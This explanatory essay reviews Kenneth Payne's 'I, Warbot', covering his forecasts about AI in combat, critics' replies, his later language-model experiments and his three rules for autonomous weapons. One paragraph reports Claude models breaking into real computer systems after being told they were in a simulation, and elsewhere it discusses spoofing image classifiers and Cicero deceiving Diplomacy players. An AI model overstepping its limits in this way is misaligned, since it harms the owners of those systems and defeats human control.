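# Kenneth Payne's "I, Warbot" and its forecasts of war with intelligent machines

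## The book, its author and the war it describes

*I, Warbot: The Dawn of Artificially Intelligent Conflict* is a book by Kenneth Payne, a strategist and political psychologist at King's College London, about how war changes when machines make some of the decisions. Hurst published it in June 2021. "Warbot" is Payne's word for a weapon system that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to make some of its own decisions in combat. He expects warbots to be superb at fighting but poor at strategy, doubts that states will ever ban them, and proposes three rules for them instead. The title comes from *I, Robot*, Isaac Asimov's collection of stories about robots that must obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being.

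Payne's parents both served in the Royal Air Force. He left academia near the end of his doctorate to become a journalist, worked for the BBC, and returned to academia about ten years before the book came out. He described this background in November 2021 in a long interview with Anja Kaspersen of the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs. The interview also covers most of the book's forecasts. Two of his earlier books, *The Psychology of Modern Conflict* and *The Psychology of Strategy*, examine how people think in wartime, and the second uses the American war in Vietnam to do so. He is now a professor of strategy at King's and advises the British Parliament's Defence Committee on AI.

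*I, Warbot* builds on an idea from Payne's earlier book, *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), which treats strategy as conscious and unconscious behaviour rooted in humanity's primate ancestry. Payne argues that war was a constant threat to early humans, and that the need to think about it shaped their minds. Every later weapon, however destructive, left decisions to that same kind of mind. One chapter is titled "Nuclear Weapons Are Not Psychologically Revolutionary" because the bomb raised the stakes of decisions that humans still made. AI is different, on this view, because it makes decisions, including decisions to attack or escalate, very fast and by non-biological processes. A review of the 2018 book from Air University Press, the US Air Force's academic publisher, begins with the popular mistake of imagining that a thinking machine will make decisions as a person would.

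The argument requires the machine to be different and in charge of something, but not to be clever. The break with the past is therefore less sharp than it sounds. A landmine also kills without anyone choosing the victim, and according to McQueen's *Book Review*, written for the Melbourne PC User Group, Payne credits victory in the Battle of Britain to automation, because the British had built radar into a system for anticipating raids and sending up scarce fighters. AI widens the range of situations in which a machine can choose.

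### How the book is organised

Payne begins with Asimov's laws and explains why they cannot work for warbots. Rules that protect people from injury are irrelevant to machines built for violence, as Hedgecock put it in *Killing machines have no moral compass*, a review for the British newspaper the *Morning Star*. McQueen reports that an early chapter examines how to build a warbot and that another, "i-Battle is joined", imagines how warbots might fight. Hoffman (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, a review for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, thought the chapter on teams of humans and machines was the best and most challenging in the book. Payne gives his own three rules at the very end, in six pages by one Goodreads reader's count. The same reader wrote that the first third of the rest covers tactics, strategy and military history, the second covers the state of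 AI, and the last part is meant to join the two.

### Which decisions pass to machines, and when

Soldiers and scholars divide war into levels. The tactical level concerns winning a single fight, the operational level combining fights into a campaign, and the strategic level deciding what the war is for and how force serves that aim. Payne's timetable follows these levels in order, starting with the tactical.

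Payne told the Carnegie Council that in the near future machines would take over decisions at "a very tactical level", such as how to fly and fight a combat aircraft. Some of this had already begun. The pilot of an F-35, the American stealth fighter, pulls the trigger but relies on information that the aircraft's software has gathered and sorted. AI would also move into dull background work like recruitment and medical appointments, which attracts less notice than a new drone and may matter as much. Later, as machines handle more individual fights, a machine might start to coordinate them and call up reserves to overwhelm an enemy at one point. Payne found that "entirely plausible" but gave no date for it.

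Payne expected people to stay involved at the strategic level for the rest of his lifetime, because he thought machines plan badly when a plan depends on what an enemy wants or how hard it will fight. Over "the next few years or a decade or so", he expected AI to work there in a team with human decision-makers. He thought artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's and perhaps motives of its own, was "a very long way" off.

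Somewhere between the campaign and the strategy, humans have to step in, at a point Payne calls a firebreak. He admitted that nobody knows where it lies. This is a more serious problem for the forecast than he made it sound, because a commander who sends in the reserves may commit a government to a longer or wider war. If a machine has made that choice, the humans above it are left with a strategy they did not choose.

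Payne was writing about narrow AI, in which each system does one task. Salisbury (2021), in *Warbots*, a review for the defence site War on the Rocks, describes how this kind of AI developed. Early researchers gave their programs toy problems, such as moving blocks around a tiny artificial world, and wrote a rule for each situation the program might meet. The programs performed badly outside the toy world. With machine learning, the researcher specifies what counts as success and the program learns how to achieve it. This produced machines that beat the best human players of chess and Go, although a program that had mastered chess was useless at Go.

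Go has far too many positions for anyone to search them all, and Payne describes a program that first narrows the options and then looks ahead. Salisbury's description of the method as "brute force", with a machine probing every possible outcome, is therefore too simple. But the two agree on the method's limit. Go is a "toy universe", a phrase Payne borrows from computer scientists, where the rules stay fixed and both players know what winning means. Air combat is somewhat similar, with each side responding to the other's moves, so Payne expected machines to be very good at it.

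AI's military history also made Payne wary of promises about the technology. Codebreaking and aiming guns were among the first uses of computers. In the 1970s the Pentagon, disappointed with the results, cut much of its funding for basic research. In the 1980s it tried again with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which funded self-driving vehicles, battle management software and a cockpit that took spoken commands. The programs of that time followed rules supplied by experts and never became flexible enough. The methods behind today's AI came back into favour from the 1990s, when large internet companies had the data and money to make them work. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer, reason and act by producing text, existed when Payne was writing. They became widely known to the public only when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, more than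 a year after the book came out.

### The battle Payne expects

According to the publisher's summary, warbots will be faster, more agile and more deadly than crewed weapons. They will fight by "spoofing and swarming to fool and overwhelm enemies", according to the Apple Books description of the American edition.

Swarming means attacking with many machines that act together. Shah (2023), reviewing *I, Warbot* for a journal of Pakistan's National Defence University, lists among the book's main conclusions that AI weapons lend themselves to swarms and to attack because they can network with one another. Payne illustrated this with the film *Edge of Tomorrow*, in which Tom Cruise's soldiers lose repeatedly, despite their courage and martial skill, to aliens that behave like a swarm of ants. He told Kaspersen that the aliens were close to his vision of AI warfare.

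Spoofing means deceiving the enemy's sensors. A program that recognises objects in pictures can go badly wrong if someone alters the picture in a way no human would notice. Payne cites an experiment in which researchers got a computer to identify a turtle, with great confidence, as a rifle. A weapon that hunts for people with rifles would be vulnerable to an enemy who knew that trick. The example also weakens the idea that intelligent machines are unbeatable. If swarms are easy to fool, speed helps an army only until its opponent finds the flaw. Payne therefore expects equipment to be disposable and its software to change all the time.

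Such a force needs fewer and different people in combat. With fewer soldiers to lead on the battlefield, an officer's technical competence would count for more and physical courage for less. Payne wonders whether armed forces would still need to raise their commanders from the age of 18 or 21 through every rank (the British services have about 19). He is sceptical of the present system, in which air forces tend to give the top job to people who flew fast jets, and asks why good hand-eye coordination should qualify anyone to run a large bureaucracy. He thinks senior commanders must still inspire others, cope with ambiguity and work out what an opponent is thinking. He also expects society's views of the military and of risk to change once fewer civilians serve.

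### Who gains and who loses

Payne used this picture of war to forecast which states would gain and lose power. Large states already heavily involved in the field, among which he named the United States, China, Russia and Britain, would sometimes do best. He also expected small countries with advanced technology, namely Singapore, Israel and Australia, to gain fighting power out of proportion to their populations. The losers would be states with large armies built on manpower and industrial-age equipment, especially where the army also helps to hold society together. He named Nigeria, Egypt, Iraq and "maybe Turkey".

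Payne argues first that an army that gives jobs and status to many men cannot easily shrink, whatever size of force the technology favours. He then argues that a country that buys its AI abroad buys "a black box", which he compares to a leased car whose driver never opens the bonnet. The weapon is only as good as its last upgrade, and the supplier controls the upgrades.

AI could also weaken nuclear powers that have few weapons. Britain keeps its whole deterrent on submarines, which AI could help find because it is good at detecting faint patterns in noisy data. Payne did not know whether anyone could yet find the submarines, but he said that in Britain's place he would plan for a second way to deliver the weapons, from the air or from land. North Korea has the same problem because it has only a handful of missiles, while the United States has enough weapons of enough kinds to avoid it.

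Turkey was an odd choice for Payne's list of losers, even with the "maybe". In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan had used Turkish-made Bayraktar drones to great effect against Armenian forces. A country can evidently have both a large conscript army and an active drone industry, but Payne's two categories don't allow for that.

The war in Ukraine is a much larger test. Russia began its full-scale invasion eight months after the book appeared, and the evidence from the war's first three years is mixed. Both armies came to depend on cheap drones that they expected to lose, and both kept modifying them to get round the other side's jamming, much as Payne had imagined. But both still needed large numbers of soldiers. Ukraine, short of troops, lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in April 2024, and Russia kept recruiting infantry on a huge scale. In Payne's defence, humans piloted most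 of those drones, by radio or fibre-optic cable, so the war tested his forecast about expendable machines far better than his forecast about machines that choose for themselves. It does suggest that armies can come to rely on expendable machines long before they shrink.

### Between the revolutionaries and the reactionaries

Payne places himself between two camps. The "revolutionaries" treat technology as though it arrived from nowhere and transformed everything it touched, while the "reactionaries" answer that war is what it has always been. Payne reminds the revolutionaries of Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, who reportedly said on hearing of the atomic bomb that it had made all his previous writing redundant, yet people still read Brodie and learn from him. He argues that the reactionaries' claim is true only in a sense too general to be useful. He thinks culture,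 war and technology act on one another. A threat leads a state to invest in a technology, the state's culture shapes what it builds, and building it changes the culture. Payne is not exactly in the middle, though, since later in the same interview he spoke of "the revolutionaries like me".

People usually frame the dispute by distinguishing the nature of war from its character. The nature of war is what strategists consider constant in all wars, namely violence, emotion, chance and politics. Its character is how people fight in a given period. Hoffman says the US military treats it as axiomatic that only the character changes. He counts Payne among those who agree, quoting the book's line that war "will remain something that is done by and to humans".

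Payne told Kaspersen that AI will change the nature of war and that this is "the really profound change". He divides the nature of war into two parts. The passion and chance described by Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who remains the field's central theorist, will survive because humans will still start wars and suffer in them. The part that consists of human minds making the decisions will not survive intact. Payne's disagreement with traditionalists, who hold that only war's character changes, is partly about words, since they can classify machine decisions as part of that character without giving up their view. But his reassurance that war will remain something done *by* humans depends heavily on machines remaining unable to do the strategist's job.

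The book was well received in the press. *The Economist* and the journal *International Affairs* both named it a book of the year, according to Payne's biographical page at RUSI, the British defence institute where he is a senior associate fellow. The *Financial Times* called it "exceptionally timely", *Foreign Affairs* called it "engaging and accessible", and Hedgecock welcomed it as an antidote to "glib optimism" about ethical AI. Most of these quotations come from the website of the book's publisher, Hurst, and publishers choose quotations that help sell books. Goodreads users were positive but less enthusiastic. Of 78 ratings, 47 gave the book four or five stars and eight gave it two, and the unhappy reviewers mostly complained that Payne wanders between topics.

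## Why Payne expected machines to fight well and plan badly

Payne sums up his forecast in a line that Hoffman quotes from page 181 of the book: "Warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists." The reviews and Payne's interviews give four premises for this forecast.

1. Tactics are mostly bounded problems. The aim is clear, and the difficulty lies in searching for a good option or controlling a fast machine.
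2. AI is extremely good at search and control.
3. Strategy also needs transformational creativity, which means thinking that changes the rules of a problem, and theory of mind, the ability to infer what another party believes, wants and intends, including its mistaken beliefs.
4. AI has neither.

Payne told the Carnegie Council that a strategist must answer a set of questions, mostly about the enemy but including one about the strategist's own side: "What do I want, even?" A program that searches for the best way to win needs someone to define winning, and that definition can change during a war. The United States went to war in Korea in 1950 to restore the border between North and South, decided that autumn to unify the country, and by the following summer was negotiating for something close to the old border.

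Payne's firebreak, the point at which humans take over from machines, follows from these premises. Sending reserves to a weak spot in the enemy's line still looks like search, so he can imagine a machine doing it, but deciding whether to accept a ceasefire doesn't look like search. However, the premises divide decisions by the kind of problem they pose, while the firebreak divides them by level of command, and these divisions don't match. For example, a corporal at a checkpoint, at the lowest level of war, has to read an approaching driver's mind to judge whether he is hostile or merely frightened.

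### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Payne takes his account of creativity from the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguished three kinds. Exploratory creativity finds something new within existing rules, like a chess player who discovers a new opening. Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when someone first described the heart as a pump. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they could not think before. Arnold Schoenberg did this in Western music when he abandoned the home key, around which composers had organised their pieces for centuries.

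Two reviewers disagree about how much creativity Payne grants to machines. Hoffman reports that, in Payne's view, AI has the exploratory and combinatorial kinds and lacks only the transformational kind. Salisbury says Payne thinks machines only appear to combine ideas. In her account, they are exploring and finding options that humans had overlooked, while only a human mind devises a truly new combination.

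The difference matters because much of generalship is combining known manoeuvres in a new order. If Hoffman is right, Payne's machines can already do much of a general's work. Salisbury's distinction is also hard to test, because a program that finds a new combination by searching has still produced something new. Payne's own examples fit Hoffman's version better. He told the Carnegie Council about a choreographer who uses a program that has studied hours of footage of dancers, and it suggests moves he might not have thought of himself.

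### Go, poker and a dogfight

The best-known case of apparent machine creativity is a move by AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which convention advised against at that stage. Commentators suspected a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. The move turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

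DeepMind could reconstruct roughly how the program chose the move. One part, trained on human games to predict which moves people make, put the chance of a human playing this one at about one in 10,000. Other parts looked ahead and estimated who would win from each position. Their estimates favored the move, so the program played it even though a human was unlikely to.

Hoffman's summary of the book places AlphaGo within the exploratory and combinatorial kinds of creativity. Payne later credited its victory to "formidable powers of memory and searching ahead" in *Will machines make strategy?*, an essay for the online magazine Engelsberg Ideas. On that reading, the 37th move was exploration of a very high order. The program found something that centuries of players had missed, but it used the same board, rules and idea of winning. Payne also recalls Lee glancing in anguish at the man across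 the table, who was only there to move the machine's stones. Lee had no opponent's mind to read, and AlphaGo beat him without any notion that he existed.

In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at poker, which seems a harder test because players hide their cards and bluff. Libratus approximated an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can profitably exploit. Such a strategy includes bluffs in the right proportion, so the program could deceive people without forming any view of what they believed. Some of what looks like theory of mind is therefore unnecessary as long as the rules are fixed and everyone is playing for chips.

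The example closest to war is a simulated dogfight that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged in August 2020. A program flying a virtual F-16 beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. Payne's case for the "incredible combatant" depends on this kind of fast control problem. But the simulator made the problem easier by giving the program its opponent's exact position, which no pilot can count on in a real fight.

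### Whether tactics are bounded at all

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (*Journal of Strategic Studies*), think Payne concedes far too much to machines, even in tactics. They argue that machine learning is inductive, meaning it generalises from past instances, while command in war demands abduction, which means working back from a puzzling fact to whatever would best explain it. In their view, neither more data nor more computing power can turn induction into abduction.

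Suppose the enemy's guns, which have fired every night for a month, fall silent. An inductive system finds that an attack followed 15 of the last 20 such silences, and predicts an attack. A commander reasoning abductively asks what would explain this particular silence. The enemy may be out of shells, moving the guns, or hoping to look weak. If scouts have also seen empty lorries leaving the sector, one of those explanations fits better than the others, even if it never came up in the previous 20 cases. The Duke of Wellington called this guessing what was on the other side of the hill.

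Shaheer Ahmad applies the argument to a recent war in *How the Nature of Warfare Affects the AI Optimism* (2026), an article for The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence. He writes that in the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, both sides abandoned their usual pattern of limited retaliation and struck each other's military sites with missiles and drones, which no model of past crises would have predicted. This is a fair point against extrapolation, but humans made the escalation models that failed, so it is little evidence about whether machines are any worse than people at predicting escalation.

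Language models did not feature much in this debate when Payne wrote. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that these models are not performing abduction when they offer explanations, though by offering them they seem to refute Hunter and Bowen. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may list a weak battery and thick oil and settle on the battery, just as a mechanic would. They argue that it does this by predicting the next piece of text from patterns in human writing, much of which records people explaining things. Newer models write out hidden reasoning steps before answering, but they produce those steps the same way. Models also tend, according to Floridi and colleagues, to supply an explanation even when the sensible answer is that nobody knows yet, and that tendency would be dangerous on a military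 staff.

This supports only half of Hunter and Bowen's argument. Floridi and colleagues accept that a model can reach the same hypothesis as a person, and that people can benefit from its suggestions if they check them. They attribute its successes to patterns in the training text and its failures to the absence of real reasoning, so it is hard to say what performance would count against their view. A commander who wants to know what is behind the hill cares whether the guess is right. To show that machines are useless in command, Hunter and Bowen would have to show that the machines' different method produces worse guesses.

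Some of the sources in Hunter and Bowen's notes weaken Payne's case more than the logic does. They cite the scholars Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who doubt that the dogfight proves much because a simpler threat fooled the program after it had become used to complicated ones. They also cite news from February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, had beaten a top Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that another computer had found. So even in Go, where nothing is hidden and the rules never change, a program can outplay champions and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit once someone points it out. Payne makes much the same point about sensors when he discusses spoofing.

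Hunter and Bowen also accuse Payne of inconsistency, saying in a note that he calls some aspects of war "less bounded" and later argues that war is unbounded. Payne could reply that an unbounded activity can have bounded parts, as running a business is open-ended but doing its accounts is not. This reply works for a missile dodging another missile, which it can do without explaining its opponent's behaviour. It works less well for a machine commanding a company of soldiers, because the enemy can decline the fight, hide among civilians or pretend to surrender, and has good reason to do what the machine's designers did not expect.

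*Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of research on machines that learn by trial and reward, traces two schools of tactics to the 19th century. Clausewitz's attention to psychology makes tactics an art, while the Swiss officer Antoine-Henri Jomini leaned towards treating it as a science. Payne says he reads Clausewitz for the psychology, but his view of tactics is much nearer to Jomini's.

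Hunter and Bowen's last criticism concerns undecidability, which they regard as the biggest obstacle to AI in command. A question is undecidable if no general procedure can give the right answer in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some questions about computer programs are undecidable, including whether a given program will ever stop. Hunter and Bowen cite a 2019 paper by Alex Churchill and colleagues, which showed that players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can build a working computer out of the cards, so no procedure can always tell who will win. They complain that Payne mentions Turing's proof and Kurt Gödel's related work on the limits of mathematics without dealing with undecidability.

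Payne probably should have addressed the objection that no procedure can always find the right move, but it also applies to human generals, and people still play *Magic* well without such a procedure. An army needs a commander who guesses better than the opposing one, and a proof that perfection is impossible doesn't show whether a human or a machine would guess better.

### Payne's revision

Payne himself made the most serious revision to the argument. In *Will machines make strategy?*, written after the language model GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he withdrew much of his claim that machines cannot read minds.

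Payne's main evidence was his own experiment. He asked a language model whose training data ended in the summer of 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine, which it did in February 2022. He suggested that the model use the probability scale from British intelligence assessments, and in nine of ten attempts it rated an invasion "likely", meaning a probability of 60 to 79 per cent. Its reasons included Vladimir Putin's defensiveness, sensitivity to slights, secrecy and tendency to manipulate. This matched the portrait of Putin by Fiona Hill, a leading American analyst of Russia, but the model's output also included the objection that Hill might be oversimplifying him.

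This is weak evidence of foresight. Payne knew the answer when he chose the question. Ten runs of one model measure its consistency but provide almost no evidence of its accuracy, because a model with a fixed bias towards predicting war would have done just as well. Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014 and massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, so the training data contained plenty of reasons for alarm. Companies also keep adjusting models after the main training data ends, which can introduce later knowledge. A proper test would ask the model about many crises, including ones that did not lead to war, and count the false alarms.

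The Engelsberg Ideas essay also reports that GPT-4 passed tests that psychologists use on children, in which someone puts an object in one place and another person moves it while they are away. A child with a theory of mind knows that the first person will look in the old place. Payne calls this understanding of false beliefs "an essential cornerstone of strategy", because deceiving an enemy means making it believe something false. He also points to Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate, make promises and betray one another. Cicero combined a language model with a planning engine of the kind used in chess and Go, and its online opponents apparently did not realise they were playing a machine.

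Payne attributed these abilities to language. People use words largely to talk about one another's motives, so a system that masters the words picks up some of the understanding that goes with them. He concluded that "We are no longer the sole strategic intelligence in town." But he kept his claim about creativity. He wrote that the models had produced no landmark work of art or literature, and that everything they made was "a knock-off, at some level", of what they had absorbed. He thought better creativity and deeper mind-reading might both require new designs.

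### Language models play the prisoner's dilemma

Payne then looked for more systematic evidence than a conversation about Putin. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets three points, and if both defect, each gets one. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the cooperator gets none. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but when the game continues, the victim can retaliate.

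The experimenters set the chance of a match ending after any round at 10, 25 or 75 per cent. Against an opponent who never forgives, cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. Cooperating therefore makes sense in the two longer games but not in the shortest.

Most of the tournaments had 24 players, made up of two copies of each of two language models and ten traditional strategies, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. All the players played each other in five phases. Between phases, successful strategies multiplied and poor ones died out. The number of copies of each strategy was multiplied by the square of its score relative to the average, so a strategy scoring 20 per cent above average would grow by 44 per cent before rounding. Across seven tournaments, the language models made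 nearly 32,000 decisions, each with a written reason.

The models nearly always survived, but they played differently from one another. In the shortest game, Google's Gemini cooperated only 2.2 per cent of the time and grew from two copies to 16, while OpenAI's model cooperated 95.7 per cent of the time and went extinct. The same readiness to cooperate hurt OpenAI's models less in the longer games, though Payne and Alloui-Cros call it a liability for the older model when the chance of ending was 25 per cent. When the chance was 10 per cent, OpenAI's newer model gained a copy in one tournament, where Gemini's number stayed the same, and lost one of its four copies in another. Anthropic's Claude, which played only in the last tournament, was the quickest to forgive and still finished ahead of OpenAI's model. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude from the models' written reasons that they reasoned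 about how long the game would last and what kind of opponent they faced, and that this shaped their moves.

Gemini's change of behaviour is the best evidence here, because it moved in the direction the arithmetic supports. The rest needs more caution, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the main conditions only once, on small models that are now well out of date. They used two language models to classify a tenth of the written reasons, and one of those models had played in the last tournament. The wording of the instructions also heavily influences how a model plays, and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a similar tournament that needed several prompts for this reason. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave every model identical instructions, so wording alone cannot explain why Gemini and OpenAI differed, but it may have affected how much they all cooperated.

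The larger difficulty is that the prisoner's dilemma is a highly simplified setting. The experimenters told each model the payoffs, the odds of another round and the goal, which was to score as many points as possible. In one of the long games, every language model did worse than a simple program that used probability to guess which of four standard strategies it was facing. That program grew from two copies to seven. *I, Warbot* would class this game as a bounded problem, and a machine that plays it well has not yet shown that it can do what Payne said strategy requires. It has shown some ability to model an opponent, which the book had treated as a human rather than a machine ability.

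### Changing the rules

That leaves transformational creativity. Floridi and colleagues grant that language models can remix and build on what they have learned, sometimes creatively, but expect them to struggle with situations that are truly new. One of their examples is GPT-3, a 2020 model that solved some analogy puzzles as well as people did, though later analysis suggested that small changes to the puzzles could make it fail. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the example is weak evidence of what machines can do now.

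Better evidence might not settle the question, because whether an idea counts as transformational depends on where one draws the boundary of the problem. If the space to explore is every legal game of Go, AlphaGo's 37th move was exploration, and so was every great move a human ever played. But the move lay outside the space if that space includes only what strong players of the time considered good practice. Boden's categories include no rule for choosing the boundary, which is a problem for an argument that relies on them to mark what machines cannot do.

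A machine that changed the rules of a problem would also need a way to tell whether the change helped. In Go, the final score provides one. A government at war has to choose its own goal, and it learns that a step was a mistake through the losses that follow.

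## Commanding warbots: Payne's three rules and his case against a ban

Armies that practise mission command tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, a blog post published six years before the book, Payne explained that this appeals because the people nearest the action usually see it best and can adapt when the plan no longer fits events. British officers had long complained that satellite links tempted generals to meddle from afar, a habit they called the "long screwdriver". Payne doubted that generals had enough attention to do this much, and he expected AI to cause the opposite problem, because a machine on the spot would decide too fast for its commander to manage how it interpreted an order.

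Social scientists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. When someone (the principal) delegates a decision, whoever takes it (the agent) may do something the principal doesn't want. A colonel manages this risk by imagining what a captain will do and learning over time how far to trust him. Payne told the Carnegie Council that AI puts the problem "on steroids", because the colonel can't imagine a machine's thinking from the inside.

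Payne makes human subordinates sound easier to command than they are. Soldiers panic, take revenge and misunderstand orders. An army can also test a machine in 10,000 simulated battles before sending it to a real one, which it cannot do with a captain. But simulations only cover situations that somebody thought to include.

### Four sources of failure

Payne starts with what engineers call normal accidents, in which one fault in a complex, tightly connected system sets off others before anyone can step in. His examples are the Chernobyl reactor and the *Challenger* space shuttle. Something similar happened with a weapon in March 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, the Tornado's identification signal wasn't working, and the soldiers at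 the controls had little time to question the classification.

The enemy can also make the weapon fail by breaking into its software or spoofing its sensors, as with the turtle that a computer mistook for a rifle.

Intentions can also change after launch, as American aims changed during the Korean War. Payne wrote in the blog post that commanders often discover what they want, and how hard they will fight for it, only as events unfold, which means they cannot upload those preferences beforehand.

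Finally, people pass on biases without noticing. Payne recalled a face-recognition program that was trained on too few pictures of Black people and labelled them as gorillas. A weapon trained on footage from a war in which only fighters travelled at night might likewise learn to target anyone on the road after dark, even though nobody had ordered it to.

Payne concedes that accidents and hacking threaten machines of every kind. Better engineering and data would reduce these problems, along with spoofing and bias. Changing intentions are a harder problem, because a machine could carry out its instructions perfectly after the people who gave them had changed their minds.

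### From Asimov's laws to Payne's

Asimov's robots must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. They must obey human orders unless that would break the first law, and must protect themselves unless that would break either of the other two. Clarke (1993) treats the stories as a thought experiment in controlling partly independent machines, and in the stories that control often fails. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury gets a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The order and the robot's unusually strong drive to preserve itself balance each other, so it runs in circles around the pool.

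A weapon cannot obey Asimov's first law. According to *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, the military also rejects the other two because it wants robots that don't take orders from just anyone and don't try to preserve themselves. Hedgecock adds that the laws do not cover machines that learn and so behave in ways nobody anticipated.

Payne's replacements, in a close paraphrase of the list Salisbury gives, are these:

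1. A warbot should kill only the people I want killed, as humanely as it can.
2. It should understand what I intend and be creative in bringing it about.
3. It should protect the humans on my side, and sacrifice itself if necessary, but not if that would cost the mission.

Suppose a commander sends a warbot to kill the soldiers holding a trench, and 20 minutes later one of them drops his rifle and raises his hands. The law of war now forbids killing him. If the people "I want killed" means those the commander had in mind at launch, the warbot may still shoot him. If it means those the commander would want dead on seeing them now, the warbot must recognise the surrender, distinguish it from a trick and work out what the commander would decide. And if the commander wants no prisoners, the rule permits a war crime, because it depends on the commander's wishes, not the law. The requirement to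 kill humanely doesn't prevent this, because it affects only how the soldier dies.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has the more basic objection that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know in advance exactly who or what it will hit. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that such a weapon strikes whatever matches a general profile, such as a shape or a heat signature. A commander who wants to kill a certain type of person therefore cannot choose which individual the weapon strikes. The ICRC considers attacks on people especially difficult to keep lawful, because a person's legal protection can change quickly just before a strike.

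The rule about intentions becomes harder to follow when circumstances change after an order is given. For example, a warbot might be sent to destroy a bridge to halt an enemy advance. If the enemy then retreats, the commander needs the bridge to pursue them. A good lieutenant would leave it standing, and so would a warbot that followed Payne's rule, as long as it detected the retreat and understood the reason for its order.

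Salisbury thinks Payne wrote the rule to avoid a Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. The warbot is supposed to check that it is still doing what its commander wants, but it is also supposed to adapt without constantly asking permission. Payne acknowledges the tension. Checking takes time and requires a radio link, which the enemy can jam. In the blog post, Payne thought it was sometimes better to pause and lose a robot than to kill the wrong people, but that pausing was a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines decide at once. The warbot must therefore judge when to ask, and the commander had reason to distrust that kind of judgement.

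Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a comparable failure in tests of its Claude models, which broke into real computer systems after testers told them they were in a simulation. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real and recklessly carried on, much as a warbot might blow up the bridge after passing the retreating enemy.

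Under the last of Payne's rules, a warbot holding a mountain road would stay there even if the enemy were overrunning a patrol from its own side a kilometre away. Human armies often choose differently. When North Vietnamese forces shot down the American navigator Iceal Hambleton in 1972, 11 men died in the attempts to rescue him, and American commanders restricted artillery fire around him during an enemy offensive. Such a rescue looks irrational if only the battle counts, but soldiers may fight better if they believe that others will come for them. The rule also leaves "the mission" undefined. If the army is holding the road to protect its patrols, abandoning one of them undermines the mission.

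Salisbury writes that this rule "generates more questions than answers", since someone must turn duty, sacrifice and honour into code. She says much the same of the whole book, though she calls Payne's attempt brave and a good starting point. In the Morning Star, Hedgecock describes the warbots as preserving themselves, which is closer to Asimov's third law than to the rule in Salisbury's list.

The rules can also conflict. Payne's blog post includes a case in which a machine must either sacrifice a friendly soldier or kill two people who are probably civilians. The rule about comrades favours shooting, and the rule about killing presumably forbids it. Asimov ranked his laws to settle such conflicts. The only ranking in Payne's list puts the mission above comrades, and the list does not mention civilians.

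The rules therefore offer little ethical guidance. They are more useful as a specification for a government buying weapons. Any army would want a weapon that kills only the intended people and follows its commander's purpose, so a government could adopt the rules without waiting for its enemies to do the same.

### The case against a ban

That matters because Payne does not expect a treaty. Hurst, the publisher, calls autonomous weapons "too useful for states to outlaw" in its website summary, and Payne gave a fuller argument to the Carnegie Council.

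Payne began with definitions. He said "AI" is a marketing term for a wide range of techniques, and that it already shapes decisions in which a human pulls the trigger, as in the F-35. The ICRC avoids this problem by defining autonomous weapons by what they do. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human intervention, whether or not they use AI. This definition includes landmines but excludes programs that only advise a human. It is a good answer to Payne's objection as he put it, but his F-35 example exposes a gap. If software chose a target and a pilot had two seconds to approve it, the weapon would fall outside the definition, even though the software had done most of the deciding.

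Payne also worries that states could cheat on a ban. A secret nuclear programme needs a lot of infrastructure, but a state is only "one upload away" from making a human-controlled weapon autonomous, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Supporters of a treaty point to earlier bans. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2014), from the international campaign for a treaty, cites the protocol that banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war. The ICRC adds an 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets, and argues that some of the most effective bans came before a weapon was in wide use.

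These precedents show that states can agree to give up a weapon in advance, but not that they could detect a hidden change of software. They are also weak evidence against Payne's third premise, that the military advantage is large. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. Landmines are more useful, and ThePrint reported in March 2026 that European states had recently left the treaty banning them because of threats from Russia.

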